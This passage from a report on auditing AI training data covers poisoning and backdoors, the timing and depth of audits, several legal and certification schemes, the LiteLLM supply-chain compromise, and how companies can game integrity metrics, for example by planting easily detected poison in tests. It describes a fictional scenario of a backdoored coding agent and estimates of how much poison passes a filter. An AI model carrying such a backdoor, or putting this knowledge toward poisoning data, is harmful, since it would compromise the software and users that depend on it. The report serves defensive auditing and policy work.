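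This weakness especially affects automated monitoring, which runs exactly the same check every time. Software that doesn't recognise a compromise in the first week is unlikely to recognise it later, so the table's weekly figure of 1.9 years is probably too optimistic for a real automated check.

### Auditing before the data is used

Auditing training data at fixed calendar intervals works poorly because the damage from poisoned data depends on what a company trains before the next audit. Suppose a company audits its suppliers every January and trains a new model at the end of each quarter. If an attacker poisons a supplier's data in February, the company will train four models on it before the next audit. That audit may find the poisoned data, but its effects will already be in the weights of all four models.

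A backdoor can do far more damage if it is discovered only after deployment. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028 on an AI coding agent that writes most new software in the United States. In their scenario, the developer discovers the backdoor nine months after the agent comes into wide use, and by then nobody can tell which of the code written since is safe. The formula gives the same average delay for annual audits that each have an 80% chance of finding a backdoor. An audit programme that most companies would consider good could therefore still allow a disaster of this kind.

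The alternative is to let events trigger audits, and to finish each audit before anyone uses the data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* partly supports this approach by asking auditors to confirm that a company's audit policies cover automated model updates, retraining and outside machine-learning libraries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it passes tests, and testing every new model version before approving it.

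A company could use triggers like these:

| Trigger | Check to finish before use |
|---|---|
| New training run | Compare the data with the approved versions, and test the filter with planted poison |
| Data refresh | List every addition, change and deletion, then sample and test them |
| New supplier, or new owner of an existing one | Examine who can alter the data, and test a batch both alone and mixed with existing data |
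| Update to the processing software | Run the new version in isolation on old data and compare the results |
| Security incident at a supplier | Recheck everything received since the earliest possible date of the attack |

The matching indicator is the number of events for which an audit was completed before the data was used, divided by the number that should have triggered an audit. A company that trained ten models and audited the data beforehand for seven of them would score 70%. An eighth audit completed a week after training would not raise this score, but it would count towards an annual total.

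An audit needs to be thorough as well as well timed. If the audit before training has only a 20% chance of catching poisoned data, the company will still train on that data 80% of the time.

Data refreshes are also hard to audit well. Grzelak and colleagues point out that software companies have established ways to review code changes, but that reviewing changes to a dataset with billions of items is much harder. They recommend extending security tests to the tools that developers build in-house to curate data, because these often lack strong protections. Auditing these tools would be practical, since an auditor can examine a few tools much more thoroughly than billions of documents.

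Event-triggered audits depend on someone noticing the event. If a supplier replaced its annotators without telling its customers, the change would be missing from both the count of audited events and the count of all events. An earlier version of FedRAMP's rules for cloud providers included a useful penalty, which allowed it to require a full initial assessment again if a provider failed to track and report significant changes.

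FedRAMP has proposed limiting follow-on assessments to significant changes since the previous one. This saves a lot of work, but if the initial assessors missed a compromise, later assessments might never re-examine the affected component. A company that audits by event therefore still needs an occasional full audit, preferably by different people using different methods. Retrieval stores that change every day need another arrangement, such as automated tests of each update with deeper audits of a sample, because nobody can carry out a technical audit every day.

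### Intervals in laws and standards

Four existing schemes show how differently rule-makers have set the interval. None of them was designed mainly to find poisoned data.

| Scheme | Who or what it examines | Interval | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI safety law | Large developers of the most powerful models | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Not on the list of required topics |
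| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | Typically a surveillance audit each year and recertification every three | Covered as a matter of management |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Annual audit and quarterly retests | Not among the main risks tested |
| FedRAMP's 20x route | Cloud services for federal agencies | Automated checks every three or seven days in the pilot, plus independent assessments | Not named in the supply-chain indicators |

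The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

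The audit covers whether the developer has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines by reference to events such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, but it does not have to cover training data. The requirement on weights more naturally refers to direct tampering, because a developer that trains on poisoned data has authorised the training, although one could argue that it also covers poisoning because poisoned data changes the weights. If a developer chose to include data poisoning in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether it had followed that part.

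The law leaves the depth of the audit to generally accepted standards and best practices. However, the auditor must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Buyers may therefore be able to judge the depth themselves, depending on how much the developer redacts. For a company that builds products on one of these models, this would count as one audit a year of one supplier, but not as an audit of the developer's own data suppliers.

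The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new model or a substantially modified one. An annual audit could easily fall several months after such a release.

**ISO/IEC 42001** covers how an organisation manages AI, and organisations can be certified to it. Management-system certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the years between. ISO/IEC's rules for certification bodies also include special audits, so audits can take place outside this schedule.

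ISO/IEC 42001 audits cover training data to some extent. The standard's reference controls include data quality and data provenance, and *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), published by Estonia's standards body, EVS, names data quality as one of the areas that make AI systems difficult to audit. But the certificate concerns the management system, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a sound process for choosing data without testing whether any particular dataset has been poisoned.

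**AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents that combines an annual audit with quarterly retests. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company. In a guide for buyers, Zeltser recommends asking for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society.

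The technical tests cover how the agent behaves in use. The Cloud Security Alliance lists hallucinations, prompt injections, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs among the risks tested. Tests for prompt injection are relevant to poisoned documents that an agent retrieves, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor from training. The standard also has a section on data integrity, but it covers the data that agents handle rather than the data that the underlying model learned from.

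FedRAMP's 20x route is an attempt to replace static paperwork with automated evidence. The pilot rules required providers to complete automated checks of their security indicators at least every seven days, or every three days under a stricter version. Checks that software could not perform were due at least every three months. New consolidated rules took effect for 20x providers on 4 July 2026, according to *The New FedRAMP Era is Here* (2026) by Schellman, a firm that carries out assessments. The pilot's three-day and seven-day intervals may not all have carried over into these rules. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a yearly interval for independent assessments, which are optional for Class A providers.

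FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has two indicators on supply-chain risk. One requires providers to keep identifying, reviewing and mitigating potential risks, and the other requires them to monitor third-party software automatically for vulnerabilities. Neither mentions training data. FedRAMP's scope centres on federal customer data, and an earlier version of the scope rule, the *Minimum Assessment Scope*, included anything likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A backdoored model that handled an agency's files could affect all three, so an assessor has a reason to ask about its training data. But a provider could reasonably read the rule as covering only its servers and software, so a federal buyer should not assume that anyone has asked about the training data.

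FedRAMP's checks are by far the most frequent of the four, and Illinois's audit is among the least frequent. A buyer can infer very little from this about which would find poisoned training data first, because neither scheme clearly requires anyone to look for it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a library that developers use to connect their software to many AI models. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, and that the exposed data included passwords and secret keys. These figures come from an AI-generated summary, so they may not be accurate.

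TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's website advertised ISO 27001 certification, which covers information security management, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor describes how a company's controls worked over a period of time.

The quality of that certification work is in dispute. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that the compliance startup Delve had handled it. Delve has faced allegations about fake SOC 2 reports, including in an anonymous online post. It denies issuing any and says independent licensed auditors produce all the final reports and opinions. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced, without naming Delve, that it would seek both certifications again.

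Even if the allegations against Delve are true, they don't establish that bad audits caused the compromise. A thorough SOC 2 audit might not have prevented this attack, because it examines a company's controls over a past period and does not inspect each new software release. The case shows that a supplier can advertise respected certifications and still distribute malicious code, but not how often this happens or whether certified suppliers suffer fewer attacks than others.

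More frequent audits would probably not have helped much either. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* cites the security company Datadog's account that the attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy on 19 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and another package, Telnyx, on 27 March. A quarterly audit would have had only about a 9% chance of falling within those eight days, and an audit of LiteLLM in early March would have missed the compromise because the affected release did not yet exist.

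A control that applies to every update is more useful against this kind of attack. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends fixing each piece of outside software to a specific version, checking its hash and scanning it for vulnerabilities before using it in training. A company that had fixed a library to an earlier, clean version would not automatically install a malicious new one. The scan is less reassuring here because Trivy is itself a scanning tool that companies use.

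The attack also reached a supplier of training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that the company, which works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach linked to LiteLLM. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. A Mercor spokesperson declined to say whether the breach was connected to that claim, or whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

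An AI developer that audited only its direct suppliers would have examined Mercor, but not LiteLLM or Trivy. This attack started two steps beyond Mercor in the supply chain, in software that Mercor did not write and that the developer may not have known Mercor used.

The breach at Mercor was reported as an exposure of information, which is not evidence that anyone altered training data. But an intruder with stolen credentials may be able to change files as well as read them. A customer would have good reason to start an audit when the breach was announced, compare its copies of earlier deliveries with Mercor's current files, and hold back anything that arrived after 24 March until it had passed a technical test. If the customer waited for its next annual audit, it might train a model on the data before checking it.

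## What happens when the indicators become compliance targets

A company that measures data integrity only for its own use has little reason to inflate the results, but it has more reason to when a good score can win a contract or satisfy a regulator.

### The duties behind the numbers

The most specific legal duties are in two articles of the EU's AI Act, which both apply to high-risk systems such as AI for recruitment and medical devices. Article 10 covers data governance. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which reproduces the amended text, providers must have suitable practices for collecting data and dealing with "the origin of data". Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not mention poisoning, but a label that an attacker has changed is an error.

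The European Commission's *Article 15* requires safeguards that include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pretrained components.

Neither article sets a minimum detection rate, a minimum share of data with a known origin, or an interval between supplier audits. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate their system is, but a system with a backdoor can be as accurate as a clean one. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act gives little indication of what would be "appropriate" against poisoning.

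Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems on the market before then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For poisoning, a lot depends on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

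Breaches of most of the Act's obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that sent a regulator a doctored indicator could face the lower fine even if its data were sound.

A numerical threshold could still arrive through technical standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that AI systems built to a harmonised standard will be legally presumed to conform to the Act once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. A draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, prEN 18282, has clauses on poisoning resistance testing and on acceptance criteria. It also lets a provider substitute other measures,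 with a written justification, where a technique is not reasonably attainable. A separate draft on datasets defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, but a carefully poisoned dataset could score well on all four.

If a final standard set a pass mark of 95% for poisoning tests, providers would have a strong reason to reach 95% and much less reason to exceed it. A standard without a number can also become a target. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a research institute's breakdown of the duty, combines matters of judgement with yes-or-no items. One of these items is whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports, and a report on a very easy test would satisfy it.

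Buyers can ask for more than the law does. The NSA guidance advises them to be cautious about any foundation model (a general model that others build on) whose developer cannot give assurances about its data and sources. This advice is not binding and sets no threshold, but a buyer can write one into a contract. A false claim of compliance can then be expensive. *How to measure AI governance compliance* (Whitenack, 2026), a software vendor's guide, warns that US defence contractors who misrepresent their compliance may risk liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

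Cyber insurers also ask applicants about their security controls, and a false answer can put the cover at risk. An insurer could ask for a poisoning detection rate too, but it would struggle to decide how large a discount to give for a particular rate, because few losses from poisoning are known. The parties to a contract or insurance policy therefore have to set any threshold themselves, as neither the Act nor the NSA guidance offers one.

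### Why a target might stop working

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If officials notice that two quantities move together and try to steer one by controlling the other, the connection can break even if nobody cheats. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

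In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's and Campbell's claims predict different kinds of damage. Under Goodhart's, the indicator stops being informative. If well-run companies tend to sign more of their datasets, signatures are a fair guide to good practice. But if buyers start to demand signatures, badly run companies will sign their datasets too, and signatures will no longer indicate good practice. Campbell's problem is worse, because the target can harm the work itself. A security team that has to sign 50 datasets by Friday may put off investigating a strange web crawl, so the data becomes less safe as the score improves.

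The argument that companies will game integrity indicators has three premises:

1. Someone rewards a company for a high score.
2. The company can raise the score more cheaply than it can make its data sounder.
3. Whoever checks the score cannot tell which of these the company has done.

If all three are true, we should expect scores to rise at many companies while their data stays much the same, though some companies will resist. A company has its own reasons to want sound data, since a backdoor in its main product could ruin the company. But much of the harm from a backdoor falls on users, and it may come to light years after the company has won the contract.

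The first premise is only partly true today, because no EU duty requires a particular score. The rewards come mainly from customers, and will probably grow as the 2027 and 2028 dates approach and providers look for something to put in their compliance files.

### Three ways to raise a score

**Planting easy poison.** Suppose a contract requires a detection rate of at least 90%. The supplier's filter catches 99% of crude poison but only 40% of well-written poison, so a test that plants equal numbers of each gives a rate of 69.5%. Improving the filter could take months and might not work, but the supplier can change the mix of planted documents in an afternoon. If 85% of them are crude, the rate rises to just over 90%, and if all of them are, it reaches 99%.

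The filter's performance has not changed. An attacker who writes well would have to plant about 420 documents to get 250 past it, not the 25,000 that a 99% detection rate would imply.

The third premise also holds well here. A buyer who receives only the percentage can't tell how hard the test was. A buyer who also receives the planted documents could read a few and notice that they are crude, but judging whether poison is realistic takes expertise, and even an expert doesn't know what the next attacker will write.

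**Changing the unit of coverage.** The choice of unit can move provenance coverage from 5% to 95%, as in the earlier example of books and web crawls. A company can also raise its coverage by redefining the units. If 20 of its 100 datasets have adequate records, its coverage is 20%. If it then splits each of those 20 into ten folders and counts every folder as a dataset, 200 of its 280 datasets have adequate records, and its coverage rises to 71% with no improvement in the records.

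This manoeuvre is hard to condemn because there is often a good reason to change the unit. Whitenack recommends counting every part of an AI product that could fail separately as its own "AI system". In his example, a customer assistant counts as six systems because it has three connections to models, two to other software and one to an outside service. Suppose the company enforces its controls on all of these except the outside service. Its coverage is 83% if it counts parts, but zero if it counts products and a product qualifies only when every part does.

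Here a buyer can address the third premise by asking for coverage by token, or for a list of datasets with their sizes, either of which immediately exposes the split folders. The company could still leave some of its data off the list, which is much harder for an outsider to notice.

A company can raise its audit frequency by replacing deep audits with questionnaires. Suppose a technical test of a supplier costs €40,000 and a questionnaire costs €500. A company that runs five technical tests a year can cancel one and use the savings to pay for 80 questionnaires, raising its total from 5 audits to 84 at no extra cost. By the delay formula, however, frequent shallow audits can take longer to find a compromise than rare deep ones.

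A checker can counter this by asking how many audits were done at each depth. The company might respond by asking its suppliers to attach a policy document to each questionnaire and recording the result as a "document review". Definitions of depth therefore have to specify what the auditor does, such as sampling the data, rather than what the audit is called.

Some indicators are easy to improve honestly. For example, software can check a database's certificate before each training run, so a company gains little by faking the share of runs that began with a check. Such indicators are safer to use as targets, but they reveal less about whether the data is poisoned.

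Regulators may also have access to more information than buyers. The amended Act on EUR-Lex gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of certain systems, including most of those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, its inspectors can enter business premises, examine data and take copies. An inspector could recount provenance coverage by token without relying on the company's figure, but would find it no easier than the company to work out how much poisoned data the filter misses.

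### Honest mistakes

A company can honestly report an inflated score if it runs the test once and passes by luck. For example, a filter with a true detection rate of 90% falls short of a 95% pass mark, but in a test with 50 planted documents it has about an 11% chance of catching the 48 or more it needs to pass.

If the company runs ten such tests with fresh documents and reports only the best, its chance of having a pass to report rises to 69%. All ten results are accurate, and the company deceives only by leaving out the other nine.

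Testers can also make a test too easy without meaning to. An engineer may plant poison from published attacks because they are convenient, and then find that the filter's designers used the same attacks. In the retrieval benchmarks discussed earlier, researchers with no contract at stake often used poison that was easy to detect because it repeated the target question.

A regulator can rarely tell gaming from error by looking at one score, but many scores together can offer a clue. Chance errors raise some scores and lower others, while gaming almost always makes a company look better. If 150 out of 200 suppliers reported detection rates between 95% and 96% when the pass mark was 95%, a regulator should be suspicious. This would not prove gaming, because an honest supplier might improve its filter until it passed and then stop. Independent tests of a random sample of suppliers would help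 settle the matter. Honest suppliers should score nearly as well again, perhaps a little lower if luck helped some of them pass, but suppliers that had tested their filters on easily detected poison would score much worse.

Each cause needs a different solution. Planting more documents reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't stop a company from picking ones that are easy to detect. Threatening to fine companies may deter deliberate gaming, but it won't help when an engineer mistakenly believes the test is realistic.

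### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from environmental audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer.

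The researchers left a control group of plants in this system and changed the rules for a treatment group. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then checked a random sample of the auditors' reports. In the second year, the auditors also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller fraction of plants. Plants in the treatment group then reduced their pollution.

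Duflo and colleagues therefore strongly support the gaming argument, but also show its limits. Reported emissions were nearly worthless while the plants controlled the auditors. Once cheating became harder and the reports more accurate, the plants polluted less, as the regulator had wanted.

The incentives in AI data audits are similar. A data supplier that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a plant in the control group, and its auditor has the same reason to be lenient.

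The Gujarat audit reforms are a weaker model for finding out whether AI data is clean. An independent agency can measure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument measures how much unknown poison a dataset contains. A second auditor can therefore confirm that the first one did the tests and reported them accurately, but not that the data is clean. The reforms made auditors more willing to report what they found, but a willing auditor of AI data may still miss a backdoor. A bonus for accuracy would also be difficult to copy, because whoever pays it has to know the right answer.

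The experiment changed several rules together, so it is hard to know which one a government should adopt if it can afford only one.

### Federal security metrics and software bills of materials

In a 2009 review of how US federal agencies measure their information security, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies relied mainly on measures of compliance. These have a limited ability to show whether a security programme works. For example, an agency can know what share of its staff has completed security training without knowing whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

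This is better evidence of Goodhart's problem than of cheating, since agencies seem to have concentrated on what their reporting instructions required. The agencies' case is closer to AI data than the Gujarat case in one respect, because agencies and organisations protecting AI data both count their defences against an opponent who wants to stay hidden.

Some newer federal schemes require stronger evidence. Whitenack describes the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Defense Department programme for contractors, whose assessors examine records, interview staff and test controls, and do not accept a policy document on its own. This makes it much harder to pass with a well-written questionnaire, but each assessment takes more work.

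Software bills of materials, which list a program's components, are the closest analogue to provenance records. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools for producing these lists on 7,876 open-source projects. They found multiple flaws that made the lists inaccurate, and described how an attacker could exploit them to introduce a malicious package undetected.

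An organisation could therefore have a bill of materials for every program it uses and still not know what the programs contain, even if everyone involved was honest. The problem is likely to be worse for training data. Software projects usually have files that tools can read to find the name and version of each package, while text copied from one website to another may carry no record of where it started. A target for the share of AI systems with a bill of materials would encourage companies to run a tool on every system but not to correct the output, because corrections would not change the score.

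### Remedies and what they cost

A company can't plant easy poison if a third party chooses the poison and runs the test in secret. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. A buyer could commission a smaller test of a supplier's filter. To support a claim that the filter catches at least 99% of a given kind of poison, the tester would need to plant about 300 poisoned documents, and the filter would have to catch them all.

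The tester needs access to a data pipeline that the supplier would rather keep private, and someone has to make sure that no planted document reaches a real product. Testing whether poison creates a backdoor, rather than whether a filter catches it, also requires training a model, which costs far more.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the supplier's staff can study each planted document the filter flags. The tester must therefore keep writing new ones. While the documents stay secret, outsiders can't judge whether they were realistic. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a hash of the full set before the test and the documents themselves a year later. Anyone could then confirm that the tester had not swapped the documents, and criticise the test if it was too easy.

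**Random back-checks.** A second assessor repeats a random selection of audits or tests. On a simple view, a false report stops being worthwhile when:

q × s × P > G

A supplier can expect to lose money by filing a false report when q × s × P is greater than G, where q is the share of reports that someone re-checks, s is the chance that a re-check exposes a false report, P is the penalty and G is what the supplier gains from lying. Suppose a false report is worth €1 million to the supplier, the penalty is €7.5 million, and re-checks expose four in five false reports. The regulator then has to re-check more than about 17% of reports, or one in six, to make lying unprofitable. If re-checks expose only one in five, the share rises to 67%.

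The formula ignores the damage to the supplier's reputation, which would add to the deterrent. It also assumes, optimistically, that the supplier always receives the same large fine. If the re-checks are poor, the regulator needs four times as many of them to achieve the same effect.

EU law now goes part of the way towards auditors whom the company does not choose. Some of the high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises need an outside assessment before they go on the market. Under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the Commission entrusts this work to an approved body acting on its behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly. Under the researchers' scheme in Gujarat, the plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

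The direct payment may be a minor weakness, because an assessor has little to gain from pleasing a company that won't choose the next assessor. The Commission can also immediately take work away from a body that does it badly. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result is a weaker safeguard if the developer still chooses the auditor, because an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

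Assigning auditors centrally also has drawbacks. Probably few people can competently test for poisoning, and a random draw could send an expert on images to a company that trains on code. Suppliers may also resist opening their data to an auditor who could be working for a competitor next month.

Some indicators are easy to raise at the expense of others, so it helps to publish them in pairs. A filter that flags every document has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%, so publishing both rates removes the temptation to flag too much. The number of audits pairs well with the share of planted faults that the auditors found, since replacing technical tests with questionnaires would raise the first and probably lower the second. Provenance coverage by dataset pairs well with coverage by token.

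Pairing one indicator with another guards against gaming only if gaming the first makes the second worse. Planting easily detected poison in a test raises the detection rate without changing the false positive rate, so pairing those two offers no protection against this tactic. It would be better to pair the detection rate with the result of a test run by an outsider. Pairing also doubles the amount of measuring, and readers must still decide how many false positives they would accept for a higher detection rate.

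**Published denominators and error ranges.** A supplier might advertise that its filter "detects 96% of poisoning". A fuller statement would be that it caught 96 of 100 planted documents, all of one type, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 99%. To get a given number of documents past the filter, an attacker would have to plant about nine times as many at the top of that interval as at the bottom.

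This remedy takes the least work, because the supplier already has the figures. However, attackers could use a list of what was tested to work out what was not. Suppliers could reasonably give the details to customers and regulators in confidence and publish only the counts. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it gives no protection against a supplier testing with poison that is easy to detect.

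| Remedy | Manoeuvre it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret third-party tests | Planting easy poison | Access to the pipeline, and new poison for every round |
| Random back-checks | Any false report that a second assessor could recognise | Repeating a substantial share of the work |
| Auditors chosen by someone else | Lenient audits | A small pool of experts, and confidentiality |
| Indicators in pairs | Raising one number at the expense of another | More measuring, and harder comparisons |
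| Published denominators and ranges | Changing the unit, and hiding small tests | Some information for attackers |

None of these prevents a company from leaving data off its list. To find such omissions, an inspector would have to compare the list with the company's storage and training logs, which requires access that the AI Office has but most buyers don't.

### In defence of flawed numbers

People who favour metrics can point out that the usual alternative is prose, which companies can also game. A supplier that has never tested anything can still write "We take a comprehensive approach to data integrity." If it has to state how many technical tests it carried out last year, it must write "0", invent a figure or refuse to answer. A zero is informative, an invented figure could count as fraud, and a refusal should lead a buyer to ask more questions.

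Whitenack similarly argues that a company which doesn't measure its AI activity against a target can only claim to have it under control. His employer sells software that produces such measurements, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point is fair. Numbers also allow comparisons over time. If a supplier's provenance coverage falls from 60% to 35% under an unchanged definition, someone can ask why, whereas two annual statements about "robust processes" would not reveal the drop.

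Flawed indicators are better at revealing neglect than at confirming good practice, because companies rarely have a reason to make themselves look worse. If a company could choose a flattering test and still reports detecting only 30% of crude poison, its filter is probably bad. A reported rate of 99% is much harder to interpret, since it could come from an excellent filter or an easy test.

A buyer or regulator could use the indicators to choose which companies to inspect, even before the gaming problem is solved. They could treat a low score as grounds for an inspection and also inspect a random selection of companies with high scores. Companies would still have some reason to inflate their scores to avoid attention, but a high score would no longer guarantee that they were left alone. The drawback is that someone has to carry out the inspections and judge what they find, and avoiding that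 work is often the reason for setting a numerical target.
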